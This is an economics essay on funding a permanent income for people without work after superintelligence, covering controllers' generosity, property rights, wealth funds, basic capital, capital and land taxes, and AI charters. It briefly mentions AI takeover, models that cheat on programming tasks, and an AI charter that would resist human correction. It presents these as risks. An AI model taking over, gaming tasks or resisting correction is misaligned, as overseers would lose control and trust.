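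The wish to be admired may last longer than sympathy. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* predicts that an enormous future population will study the few people who were alive when superintelligence arrived. Alexander was urging well-off readers to do something more memorable than get rich, but controllers could also decide that ending poverty would be a good way to be remembered. This would motivate them only if they expected future people to admire generosity.

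### Controllers who are cruel

An indifferent controller would leave people alone, so someone else might help them, but a cruel one could do worse than let them go hungry. Some people enjoy dominating or hurting others. They are usually restrained because victims can fight back and large crimes need many accomplices. Obedient AI would remove both restraints. With sufficiently advanced brain implants, a controller might even be able to make people serve willingly, and then use them to capture others.

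The possibility that an owner is cruel weakens the argument from the most generous owner. Having more owners also makes it more likely that at least one is cruel. If each of ten owners had an independent 5 percent chance of being cruel, the chance of at least one cruel owner would be about 40 percent. A generous owner's money can make up for owners who give nothing, but it cannot make up for one who tortures people.

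Generous owners might set up protected territories, and a cruel owner would have little to gain from attacking a well-defended one. But people living under the cruel owner would first need a way to get there. The outcome would depend on borders and the military balance, which calculations about giving do not account for.

The likelihood of cruelty is very hard to estimate. Many rulers have abused people they had no reason to fear, but some of them won power by violence, and the founder of a software company may be a different sort of person. According to one theory, power does its damage mainly by surrounding rulers with flatterers. If so, honest AI advisers might make powerful people less dangerous, though they would not help against a ruler who understood the harm and wanted it.

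### Whether today's owners would still own anything

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that human owners will keep what they own. Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect this. *Dos Capital* quotes several people who agree, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Yudkowsky compares a legal claim on a superintelligent world to an index card marked "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waved at the sea.

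Property rights last only as long as someone with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, but this did not protect them from Spanish soldiers. Similarly, if a chief executive had a superintelligence that obeyed nobody else, the company's board might be legally entitled to dismiss the executive but unable to do it.

The effect on the permanent payment would depend on who ended up in charge. If an AI took over and cared nothing for people, there would be no payment. If it cared about everyone, it might share out the wealth regardless of who had owned it, and nobody would need the old owners to be generous. If other people took over, such as the officials or generals who commanded the most capable AI, the payment would depend on their generosity, and pledges by today's founders would be poor evidence of what would happen.

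Humans could also lose their property gradually and legally. Mowshowitz argues that the highest returns would go to AI systems instructed to maximize them. If the law let those systems own things, they would end up with nearly all the capital, even without theft. They might later agree to seize what people had left while respecting one another's claims. Denying AI systems property rights would avoid this, but Mowshowitz thinks it would make it very hard for them to do business.

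Alexander agrees that property might not survive but thinks it has a reasonable chance of surviving. AI companies now train their models to follow a written specification that includes obeying the law. An executive who wanted a superintelligence to serve only them would have to get the specification changed, or the model secretly retrained, without any employee warning the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison patients. If the models kept following the specification, the new economy would grow out of the old one, and money would keep its value partly because nobody had time to replace it.

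This is a good argument against a plot by one person, but a weaker one against a plot by a whole company, or by a company and a government together, because the people who are supposed to raise the alarm might all gain from keeping quiet. The argument also assumes that the training works, and critics point out that models trained on such specifications still cheat on programming tasks.

A government can protect the property of its friends while ignoring everyone else's votes, as many autocracies already do. Some of Alexander's readers leave out this possibility when they argue that fears of a permanent oligarchy are self-refuting. They reason that if today's political order survives, citizens can vote for a basic income, and if it collapses, the oligarchs have no reason to expect their own property to be safe.

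Mowshowitz is more optimistic about giving than about property. In *Dos Capital*, he agrees with Drago and Laine that support for people without leverage would be charity, whether it came from a government or a private donor, and that people without capital would die without it. But he expects that most small groups in control of superintelligence would redistribute something, since the cost would be small compared with their wealth. His view on whether controllers would be willing to pay is close to Alexander's.

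Even a group that seized control might not keep it, and its fall might not help the people who depended on it. Rome's senators grew rich at the expense of free farmers, many of whom fell into debt and became their tenants. Later emperors bound many of these tenants to the land by law. But the senators had come to depend on soldiers from outside their own class, and by the eighth century military aristocracies had replaced them as rulers almost everywhere in the former western empire. Peasants remained tied to the land for centuries afterwards. Owners who relied on AI for their defence could similarly lose their position to the AI or to whoever commanded it, and people living on the owners' gifts could find themselves under new rulers who had never promised them anything.

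## The case for ownership or law instead of gifts

People who agree that a permanent payment would become cheap may still prefer a legal right to it, or a share in the machines that produce the income, to depending on anyone's kindness. They would want to secure either one soon, while they still have work and votes to bargain with. Similarly, the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model hold out for the vote because they cannot trust a promise of future transfers.

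### Five degrees of control

Trammell and Ho put philanthropy, which gives recipients no control over the capital, at the bottom of their ordering. Under a universal basic income, recipients can vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also has a shareholder's powers, and it can collect dividends even from a company that has moved abroad. With universal basic capital, people vote their own shares and receive their own dividends without going through the state.

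The last design adds physical control. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment and hold what Trammell and Ho call a "kill switch", a device that could redirect the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it. They concede that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a careless version would be very dangerous, but they think it illustrates an important point, that people who could no longer strike could still switch off machines.

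The order is not strict. A democratic government that votes one large block of shares might influence companies more than millions of people with a few shares each. Much also depends on the kind of share, since some carry no votes and others could let small shareholders veto certain changes.

Each design could fail in its own way:

| Design | What recipients have | Who could end it, and how |
|---|---|---|
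| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners, by no longer giving |
| Basic income | A vote | The legislature, by repealing it or letting inflation erode it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A vote, and shares that the state holds for them | The government, by spending the fund or keeping the dividends |
| Basic capital | Shares of their own | The holders, by selling; managers, by withholding dividends or issuing new shares |
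| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares and a physical veto | Whoever disables the switches or builds machines without them |

Suppose citizens own 50 of a company's 100 shares, and the managers issue 100 new ones to themselves at a low price. The citizens still have their 50 shares, but these now entitle them to a quarter of the profits instead of half. Company law in rich countries generally protects small shareholders against this, but only as long as the courts enforce it.

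Kill switches would lose their power as a threat if the owners put them only on existing machines. If machines multiplied as fast as output does in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, the original ones would make up 1 percent of the total after 28 years, and switching them off would barely affect the owners. A lasting veto would have to cover new machines too, and people would need a way to check that it did.

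### The philanthropic equilibrium

Gifts could also continue without any law. Suppose the owners of the robots trade with one another and help protect one another's property, but each refuses to deal with any owner who has not made a yearly transfer to the rest of the population. Owners then have to give in order to do business with one another. Trammell and Ho call this a "philanthropic equilibrium", meaning that no owner gains by being the only one to change course.

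Even a completely selfish owner might keep paying. Let *c* be the yearly cost of the transfer, *v* the yearly value of the other owners' cooperation, and *δ* the value of next year's income relative to this year's. An owner who stops paying saves *c* every year but loses *v* every year from the next year on. Paying is therefore at least as good as stopping if

$$c \le \delta v$$

If the transfer costs 1 percent of an owner's income, cooperation is worth 20 percent, and *δ* is 0.95, withholding the transfer saves the owner 1 percent but causes a loss worth 19 percent.

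The owners could cooperate just as well without giving anything to anyone else, so Trammell and Ho think that it would take luck for them to arrive at an arrangement that includes giving, and that a shock could end it. For example, a cyberattack might cause one owner to miss a payment. The others could cut that owner off, but they would lose a valuable partner. If they overlook the missed payment, another owner may expect to get away with skipping one too.

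The owners could also all agree to drop the condition. Each would then keep the 20 percent from cooperation and save the 1 percent, and the recipients would have no say. After millionfold growth the saving might be only 0.0001 percent, and the owners might not bother to renegotiate, but then the payment would continue out of habit or kindness rather than because of the threat of punishment. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an equilibrium.

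They do not conclude that people without economic power are bound to lose their income. Taxes work in a similar way, since a rich person who cheats faces a legal system that other taxpayers pay for. Developed countries also already make large transfers to people whose labour has little market value. But the people who receive a state pension can vote, so taxpayers cannot cancel it on their own.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

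In April 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposed a form of shared ownership through a Public Wealth Fund, which would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. The fund is one of several ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". According to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund could invest both in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens.

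The proposal leaves open who would put money into the fund. Gardels notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an annual tax on companies above a certain size, equal to 2.5 percent of their market value and payable in shares. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. Weeks, who writes a newsletter, quotes Altman as saying he no longer believes in basic income as much as he did and prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else".

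In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable to the government in shares (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). In a survey that month, about seven in ten Americans supported a transfer of that size (Fortune, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, 2026). Sanders's office says the levy would create a $7 trillion fund. At a 4 percent return, the fund would pay every American about $820 a year, which is not enough to live on.

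Growth would change this. Suppose the American economy were 100 times larger, and the companies that owed Altman's tax received nearly all income and paid out 40 percent of their profits as dividends. The shares from the first year of the tax would then pay every American $95,300 a year. A small transfer of shares could therefore fund the payment, if people still owned those shares when the growth came.

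Several critics doubt that OpenAI intends to bring any of this about. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, quotes Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, who finds the ideas reasonable but sees a gap between naming solutions and building the mechanisms to achieve them. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the document "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" and suggested that the industry put its lobbying skills behind such policies. These are good reasons to keep OpenAI from drafting the fund's rules, because the company could leave itself a way out, but they don't justify rejecting the fund. OpenAI has since invited others to challenge its ideas, and its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces grants to 14 independent projects.

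Other critics object to the fund itself. In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the fund would make social programmes depend on the AI industry's success. Zuckerman worries that a fund might shield AI companies from regulation and competition. If a safety rule would cut every voter's dividend, politicians might hesitate to pass it. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) also objects to plans that entangle business and government. The fund could reduce this conflict of interest by investing across the economy, but under full automation nearly every profitable company would run on AI.

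Korinek and Lockwood regard widely held AI shares as a kind of insurance because their payouts depend on the industry's success. The shares will pay the most if AI takes over most work, when people will need the money, and little if AI disappoints, when most people will still have wages. The insurance works only if the fund adds to existing benefits. If it replaced them and the industry then collapsed, people could lose their dividends during a recession.

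A government could also own a great deal without its citizens receiving anything. Zuckerman reports that the US government has recently taken large stakes in Intel, US Steel and other companies, but no citizen can claim a personal share of the income. Even a state that has long paid dividends, as Alaska has, may draw on the same fund for its budget.

### What the DeepMind economists recommend

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay from July, assesses eleven policies by how much agency and democratic power each would give people, how well it would protect their welfare, how feasible it would be, and how durable it would be across scenarios. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind. The company's DeepMind Institute, which launched in September (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*), publishes the essay.

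A DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses several AI agents as evaluators to compare 24 policies, covering cases from mild disruption to an economy with no work left. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which the government pays people with low incomes and pays them less as they earn more. For example, someone with no income might receive $25,000 and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned. Someone who earned $20,000 would then receive $15,000, and the payment would end once earnings reached $50,000.

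A negative income tax suits a period when nobody knows how many jobs AI will take, because the payments rise automatically as wages fall. If all wages disappeared, it would become a basic income for people without capital. But a legislature could repeal it by an ordinary vote, just as it could repeal a basic income.

### Shares that nobody can sell

Taxing capital and giving people capital can produce the same incomes. A 30 percent tax on capital income, divided equally, gives everyone the same income as equal shares in 30 percent of the capital. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, still expect the two policies to work out differently. With a tax, the owners keep the assets and have a reason to hide them or move them abroad. They would also lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than their own income. If capital income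 grew by 18 percent a year and the payment by only 10 percent, recipients' share of capital income would halve in about ten years. Giving people shares avoids this because dividends rise with profits, though that matters mainly to those who want recipients to keep up with the owners.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss a tax that would be harder to dodge. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments auction permits to build robots and computers and pay out the revenue as a dividend. Owners have to buy a permit before building a machine, so they have less opportunity to hide the machine from the tax office afterwards.

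Basic capital has a different weakness, which is that people might sell it. Growiec and colleagues insist that nobody should be able to transfer their holding or accumulate other people's, because the policy would then stop reducing inequality. Even if only 3 percent of the remaining holders sold each year, half would have sold within 23 years and would have no holding to leave their children.

From 1992 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher that they could exchange for shares in state companies, put into an investment fund or sell. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, so many families needed cash, and few could judge what a share in a steelworks was worth. Many sold their vouchers cheaply, and others gave them to investment funds that later collapsed or disappeared. Managers bought up their workers' shares and took control of many companies.

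A ban on sales would have prevented only some of this. Several of the largest Russian fortunes in oil and metals came from 1995 auctions in which the government let a few well-connected bankers acquire large stakes at low prices. Citizens could have kept every voucher and still lost these companies, because the state itself transferred the stakes to the bankers.

The ban would also have to cover loans. Someone who borrows $50,000 and promises the lender all future dividends has in effect sold their shares. Trammell and Ho mention a similar rule for basic income, under which people could not borrow freely against future payments, just as Americans cannot borrow against their social security.

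People who cannot sell their shares have to accept what managers do, whereas ordinary shareholders can punish bad management by selling, which lowers the share price and makes it harder for the company to raise money. In 1994, the economist John Roemer proposed a way around this problem, which Growiec and colleagues list as a forerunner of basic capital. Under his scheme, each adult receives coupons that can buy shares but cannot be turned into cash. People can switch from shares in a badly run company to shares in a better one, but they cannot spend their capital, and it returns to the state when they die.

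Cash would give people more freedom. Someone with a basic income could buy bonds, shares or a family farm, or spend everything and trust the next payment to arrive. Trammell and Ho note that governments usually need a good reason to give people a particular thing instead of money. One reason they suggest is that people may save too little because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. A large fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can, especially if small investors cannot buy into private companies.

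The best reason is probably that each person's ownership also protects other people. A few very rich owners with armies of drones could dominate everyone else, and widespread ownership would make that harder. But one person among 340 million can't prevent it by keeping their shares, so it makes sense for each person to sell if they need the money, and if everyone sells, they all lose the protection. Trammell and Ho compare this with the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects gun owners' neighbours as well as the owners themselves.

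The argument is weaker for shares without votes, which provide an income but no influence over companies. If basic capital consisted of such shares, cash might be better for anyone who could be trusted to save.

### Trusts, constitutions and charters for AI

A controller who wanted to make a gift permanent could put assets into a trust. Trustees would own the assets and have a legal duty to use them for the recipients, and the controller could give up the right to take them back. Owner D, from the earlier example, owns a tenth of the economy and gives away a tenth of the income from it. If D put a tenth of those assets into a trust for all Americans, the trust could make the same payment, and neither D nor D's heirs could stop it by changing their minds.

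Trustees could still waste a trust's money, and a government could still take it. In medieval England, rich people left land to pay priests to say masses for their souls forever. Parliament abolished these endowments, called chantries, in 1547, and the Crown took the property. England's rulers had become Protestant and no longer believed that such masses helped the dead. A trust for people without work would face the same danger if later rulers stopped thinking they were worth supporting.

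A constitutional right would be harder for rulers to remove. Amending the US constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and the approval of 38 of the 50 states. But if the right guaranteed a fixed number of dollars, 3 percent inflation would halve its value in about 23 years without anyone repealing it. A right to a fixed share of output would grow with the economy.

But a constitution is useful only if officials obey it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, yet over the next two years Stalin's secret police shot hundreds of thousands of people. If AI replaced the police and soldiers, nobody would be left to refuse such orders.

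That is the main reason to consider building the promise into the AI itself. Developers could train the systems that run the economy to follow a charter that requires the payment. The systems would refuse orders to stop it and refuse to help train successors without the same rule. This might work better than any earlier legal safeguard, because the controller's workers and guards would be AI systems that all protected the payment.

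Whether the charter protected the income would also depend on who could rewrite it. If the controllers could retrain the systems whenever they liked, the charter would be little more than a statement of their present intentions. A charter that nobody could change would avoid that problem, but any mistake in it might last forever. Safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI whose training has gone wrong, and a system that resisted all changes to its charter would resist those corrections too.

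One compromise would be to require several institutions to approve any change. Suppose five of them hold keys, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wanting to end the payment in a given decade. The chance that at least three want to end it is about 6 percent, and that all five do, about 0.03 percent. Requiring unanimity would make the payment very hard to cancel, but it would also let any one keyholder block an increase or the correction of an error. It would not protect against a controller who could build a new system without the charter and use it to defeat the old one.

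No law or charter can bind a controller who is stronger than everyone else and does not want to pay. But a law or charter can be useful if it makes cancellation less likely. Cutting the chance of cancellation from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent would raise the payment's chance of lasting a century from 37 to 90 percent. An improvement on that scale is most plausible when several controllers hold power, because a written rule sets out what each of them owes. If one misses a payment, the others can see it and have an agreed reason to act against it.

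## How much growth and revenue the payment would need

Laws and shares can only distribute what the economy produces. After hundredfold growth, paying every American $25,000 a year would take about a quarter of 1 percent of output, which almost any government could raise. But people could lose their wages when the economy was only two, four or ten times its present size. The payment would be much harder to afford then, and would depend heavily on how much of the new income governments could collect.

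### How much of the income a government can collect

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how capable AI would have to become before public revenue from it could pay for a basic income. As its benchmark, the paper uses a basic income equal to 11 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output in a year. In 2024 that would have given every American adult $12,000, which is below the official poverty line for someone living alone.

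Nayebi estimates that to fund the payment, AI would have to become 5.6 times as productive as automation was before AI, or 3.2 times if governments collected a third of the income from AI. These multiples apply only to the tasks that machines can do, which Nayebi puts at 42 percent of all tasks, so they are not the factors by which the whole economy would have to grow. If a machine could check 100 invoices an hour before AI and can now check 300 equally well, its multiple for that task is 3. Nayebi assumes that AI doesn't extend the range of tasks machines can do or create new jobs.

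In a slightly condensed form, the formula for the threshold is

$$\gamma^{*} = \left(\frac{b}{\Theta\,(1-c)\,R_1}\right)^{\sigma}$$

where *γ*\* is the multiple that AI has to reach and *b* is the transfer as a share of GDP. *Θ* is public capture, meaning the fraction of AI income that governments end up with through taxes or ownership. Running costs and compliance use up a fraction *c* of that income first. *R*<sub>1</sub> is the share of national income that automated capital would earn if AI added nothing, and *σ* measures how easily the economy can replace one task with another.

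For the United States, Nayebi sets *c* at 60 percent, *σ* at 0.66 and *Θ* at 14.5 percent, roughly the rate companies actually pay in federal corporate tax. The remaining figures make *R*<sub>1</sub> about 14.1 percent. These values give a result of 5.6, which falls to 3.2 if *Θ* is raised to 33 percent.

A smaller transfer has a lower threshold:

$$\gamma^{*}(b) = \gamma^{*}(0.11)\left(\frac{b}{0.11}\right)^{0.66}$$

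For a transfer of 5 percent of GDP, the last factor is about 0.59, which lowers the threshold from 5.6 to 3.3 at the current capture rate, and from 3.2 to 1.9 if governments capture a third. At today's output, this transfer would give each American about $4,800 a year.

The figure of 5.6 describes an impossible economy, however. After costs, 40 percent of the income from capital is left, and the government collects 14.5 percent of that, or 5.8 percent of all capital income. Even if capital earned every dollar in the country, the revenue would be only 5.8 percent of GDP, about half of what the transfer costs. Dividing the cost of each transfer by the fraction of capital income that the government collects gives the share of national income that capital would have to earn:

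| Transfer | Public capture | Nayebi's threshold | Capital share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of GDP | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% |
| 11% of GDP | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 5% of GDP | 14.5% | 3.3 times | 86% |
| 5% of GDP | 33% | 1.9 times | 38% |

Only the last row is close to the capital share that rich countries have now.

Another problem is how the model represents AI. Nayebi multiplies the weight of automated tasks in the economy rather than the amount that machines produce, so raising the multiple is like giving the same machines more tasks to cover. In the calibrated model, doubling AI's productivity while capital and labour stay the same would cut total output by about 36 percent. Better AI should raise output, so the multiples are a poor guide to when AI could pay for a basic income.

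The revenue calculation does not depend on them, and it supports Nayebi's main conclusion that capable AI is not enough to fund the transfer. At current capture, no improvement in AI could fund a transfer of 11 percent of GDP. The allowance for costs may be too large, because national income already leaves out the electricity and other supplies that companies buy. But even with no deduction for costs, capital would have to earn 76 percent of all income to fund the transfer.

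Capturing a third is ambitious but not unheard of. Japan's effective corporate tax rate for large companies is almost 30 percent, while the United Arab Emirates charges 9 percent. Tax rates understate what some governments receive because they leave out investment income. Abu Dhabi owns large investment funds, and Singapore's government is allowed to spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves.

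Countries that mainly buy AI services from abroad would have a harder time raising the revenue, because most of the profit would be recorded elsewhere. They could tax payments for those services as the money leaves the country, but multinational companies are good at moving profits through royalties and cloud contracts.

Nayebi finds that a monopoly would make the transfer easier to fund because it would earn larger profits for the government to tax. Breaking up the monopoly would reduce that revenue, but it would also lower prices, so people would need less money to buy the same things.

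### Affordability after modest growth

Nayebi's transfer is a fixed share of GDP, so growth alone never makes it easier to fund. If the payment were instead a fixed $12,000 for every adult, doubling the economy would cut its cost from 11 percent of output to 5.5 percent.

Suppose that capital earns half of all income, which is somewhat more than today, and that costs again use up 60 percent of it. The growth required in the United States, with an unchanged population, would be:

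| Payment per year | Public capture | Growth factor needed | Years at 3% growth | Years at 18% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 per adult | 14.5% | 3.8 | 45 | 8 |
| $12,000 per adult | 33% | 1.7 | 17 | 3 |
| $25,000 per person | 14.5% | 9.0 | 74 | 13 |
| $25,000 per person | 33% | 4.0 | 47 | 8 |

An economy four times its present size could provide $25,000 for every American if the government collected a third of the income from capital, so a modest payment does not need hundredfold growth. Reaching that size would take eight years at the 18 percent growth in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, and people without wages would need some other support in the meantime.

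The table is optimistic in that it allocates all of the revenue to the payment, leaving other taxes to fund everything else governments do. Most federal revenue now comes from income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to replace that money as well.

### What to tax when capital can move

Some proposals would tax AI software, for example by charging for each token, the small chunk of text that AI models read and write. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to work at first, since very few people own the leading AI companies. But software is easy to copy, so they expect that once AI can do every essential task, software will be abundant and the chips and robots that run it will be scarce. The income would then go to whoever owned the hardware, and a tax on software would raise almost nothing. They recommend funding a basic income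 from taxes on capital, including computing hardware and robots.

Trammell and Patel also favour taxing capital, but they think full automation would make this harder. Owners can already avoid a tax rise by putting new machines in another country while the old ones wear out. If capital earns 5 percent a year, an owner with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment into one will have twice as much there as in the other after about eight years. At 100 percent a year, this takes less than one year. Advanced equipment also wears out or goes out of date quickly. Graphics chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, compared with 5 to 10 percent for capital in general, so there is less old capital left to tax.

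Factories today need skilled workers nearby, which keeps many factories in countries with high taxes. Automated factories could operate almost anywhere, and some might eventually operate in international waters or in space, where no government has an obvious right to tax them.

Countries could agree to tax capital at the same rate, but one that refused would attract investment from all the others. Large countries can now punish a tax haven without losing much themselves. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. This worked because a tax haven with few people has a small economy. With full automation, a haven could draw in so much capital that its economy outgrew those of the countries trying to punish it.

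Albrecht replies that a capital tax would hurt workers even if every country joined in. Suppose savers will invest only if they earn at least 4 percent after tax. With a 50 percent tax, a machine must earn 8 percent before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn only 5 or 6 percent. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce less and are paid less. An international agreement could stop owners from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

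This is a good reason to avoid high capital taxes while most people still have jobs. It is weaker under full automation, when people have no wages left to lose. It also matters much less when the tax is small. If capital earned all income and the payment cost 1 percent of output, a 1 percent tax on capital income would pay for it. A machine would then have to earn 4.04 percent before tax, instead of 4, to leave its owner with 4 percent.

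Taxes on capital would also slow growth, which in an automated economy depends on how much owners reinvest. If they reinvested everything and earned 18 percent a year, the economy would be about 100 times larger after 28 years. If a 1 percent tax took part of their income and recipients spent the money, the economy would end up about 4 percent smaller than without the tax. With a 50 percent tax, it would be only 11 times larger than today. Trammell and Patel would accept a considerable loss of growth because they want to stop inequality from widening without limit. Someone who only wanted to prevent poverty could choose the 1 percent tax.

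Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin, who says governments could tax consumption or land instead. In a note added after their essay appeared, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat tax on consumption would not discourage saving, because people would pay the same rate whenever they spent their money. But controllers who reinvested nearly everything would pay very little. If they spent 2 percent of output on themselves, raising 1 percent of output from them would take a 50 percent tax on their spending. Growiec and colleagues add that consumption taxes may fail if AI systems use much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

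Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply, but a land tax can never raise more than land earns. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources, including land but not the extra value of city locations, earn about 5 percent of all income. They consider this far too little to limit inequality.

A tax on income from land and other natural resources would be enough to pay everyone at today's standard of living. If natural resources still earned 5 percent of income after tenfold growth, they would bring in about $48,000 a year for each American. After hundredfold growth, they would bring in about $77,000 for each person in the world. Governments would have to take most of the income from land to raise nearly this much, and assessors would have to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. The tax would also miss data centres in orbit. Even so,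 governments could afford to support everyone without taxing any machinery, as long as they taxed the land under much of it.

### What the payment has to buy

These calculations assume that $25,000 will buy at least as much as it does today. That is likely for things that machines can make, but it may not be true of land, because the Earth's surface is limited.

The effect on housing would depend on where people were willing to live. Trammell and Patel expect the super-rich to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but take no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Land away from cities could therefore stay cheap for a long time, until solar panels and robot factories began to cover it.

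After that, land could become the most expensive part of the payment. Suppose a person who receives $25,000 a year spends $2,500 of it on land, mostly through rent, and land rents rise as fast as the economy. After hundredfold growth, the same land would cost $250,000. The payment would have to be $272,500, or 2.9 percent of American output instead of 0.26 percent. Further growth could never bring that share below 2.6 percent, because the cost of the land would rise with output.

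A land tax would partly offset this, since its revenue would rise with rents. Governments could also give people secure homes instead of money for rent. A retired couple who owned their house would not need a larger income when land prices rose, as long as nobody taxed them on its higher value.

Growth would help even less with goods that people want because few others have them. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expects old works of art, and eventually any object from before superintelligence, to become enormously valuable. He does not think unequal ownership of them would be a very harmful form of inequality. That seems right for paintings, but less so for places in a community. If rich newcomers bought every house in a town, its former residents could live comfortably elsewhere and still lose their neighbours.

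What counts as a necessity also changes as other people get richer. In 1776 Adam Smith classed a linen shirt as a necessity in Britain because a labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without one, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Today it is hard to find a job or use a bank without a phone. If most people in a rich future used brain implants to talk to one another, an income that did not cover an implant could leave its recipients very isolated.

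### A fixed income or a fixed share

The payment could keep up with rising standards by growing with the economy. Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money would quickly become irrelevant, and they would tie it to total output or to income from capital. If prices were stable, a fixed income would still buy as much food as before, so it would mainly lose its effect on the distribution of income.

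In the United States, with an unchanged population, a fixed income of $25,000 compares with a fixed share of 1 percent of output as follows:

| Doublings of output | Growth factor | Cost of $25,000 each, as a share of output | Payment per person from 1% of output | Average output per person, as a multiple of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | $950 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.6% | $3,800 | 15 |
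| 4 | 16 | 1.6% | $15,200 | 61 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.82% | $30,500 | 122 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.20% | $122,000 | 488 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.026% | $976,000 | 3,900 |

The fixed share of output pays less than the fixed income until the economy is about 26 times its current size, which would take 110 years at 3 percent annual growth or 20 years at 18 percent. People who lost their jobs early would get $950 a year from an owner's generous-sounding promise of 1 percent of output forever.

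A rule could pay a fixed amount or 1 percent of output, whichever was larger. The payment would start at 26 percent of output, fall as a share while the economy grew, and settle at 1 percent. Controllers would give up the largest share at the beginning, when they were still competing with one another and had the most to lose by paying.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040, yet world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. Alexander's summary of the scenario, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports that its dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend follows the production of computing power because most other things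 become so cheap that their prices are a poor guide.

Population growth would raise the share of output needed to pay a fixed income and reduce the amount a fixed share of output provides each person. Some countries' populations have grown by 3 percent a year, a rate that would increase a population 19-fold in a century. If output also grew by 3 percent a year, the cost of a fixed income would never fall as a share of output. If output grew 128-fold while the population grew 16-fold, paying each person $25,000 would take 3.3 percent of output, compared with 0.2 percent if the population stayed constant. A fixed share of 1 percent would then provide only $7,600 each.

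Parents today have a reason to have fewer children, because each additional child leaves less money for the others' education and inheritance. A full payment for every child would remove much of this reason. Trammell and Patel expect that if governments permanently capped inequality, the people with the most children would inherit the Earth. The problem would be worse if digital copies of people also qualified, because someone with enough computers could quickly create a million recipients.

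People born later could also be much poorer than those who had been saving for longer. Alexander imagines the eight billion people alive today living for a thousand years and investing part of their basic income throughout. People born near the end of that period would receive the same yearly payment but have none of the savings. The widest gap might then be between early and late generations rather than between today's billionaires and everyone else.

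### If resources buy years of life

In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, people receive claims to distant parts of the universe and many sell theirs for assets on Earth, so today's rich end up with most of the galaxies. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team moved this material out of the main text because it feared that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

If resources buy years of life, as critics of the epilogue argue, a small share could never be enough. Suppose someone owns a share *s* of all usable energy *R* and needs an amount *e* for each year of life. They can then live for

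$$L = \frac{sR}{e}$$

years. If an equal share would last someone 10 trillion years, then 1 percent of an equal share would last 100 billion. Discovering ten times as much energy would lengthen both lives tenfold, but the poorer person would still miss 99 percent of the years they could have had. A millionfold increase in output makes food trivially cheap, but it does nothing to close this gap.

Others reply that the absolute gain matters more than anyone's rank. Someone with a thousand times their present income, whose family no longer ages or falls ill, has received an enormous gift, and it is still valuable even if a stranger owns a galaxy. Most people would readily choose that life over their present one.

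Both sides can be right, because they are comparing the same life with different alternatives. That life is wonderful compared with life today but still a severe loss compared with an equal division of the universe, at least for anyone who would value their trillionth year about as much as their hundredth. Many people may not value it that much, and accidents or boredom might end most lives long before the energy ran out.

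The objection also barely affects what a payment must cost in the next few centuries. If all 8.3 billion people used energy at the present American rate of roughly 10 kilowatts each, they would need about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. A tiny share of sunlight could therefore support everyone for as long as the Sun lasts, about another five billion years, though who stores the rest would matter to anyone who hoped to live longer than that.

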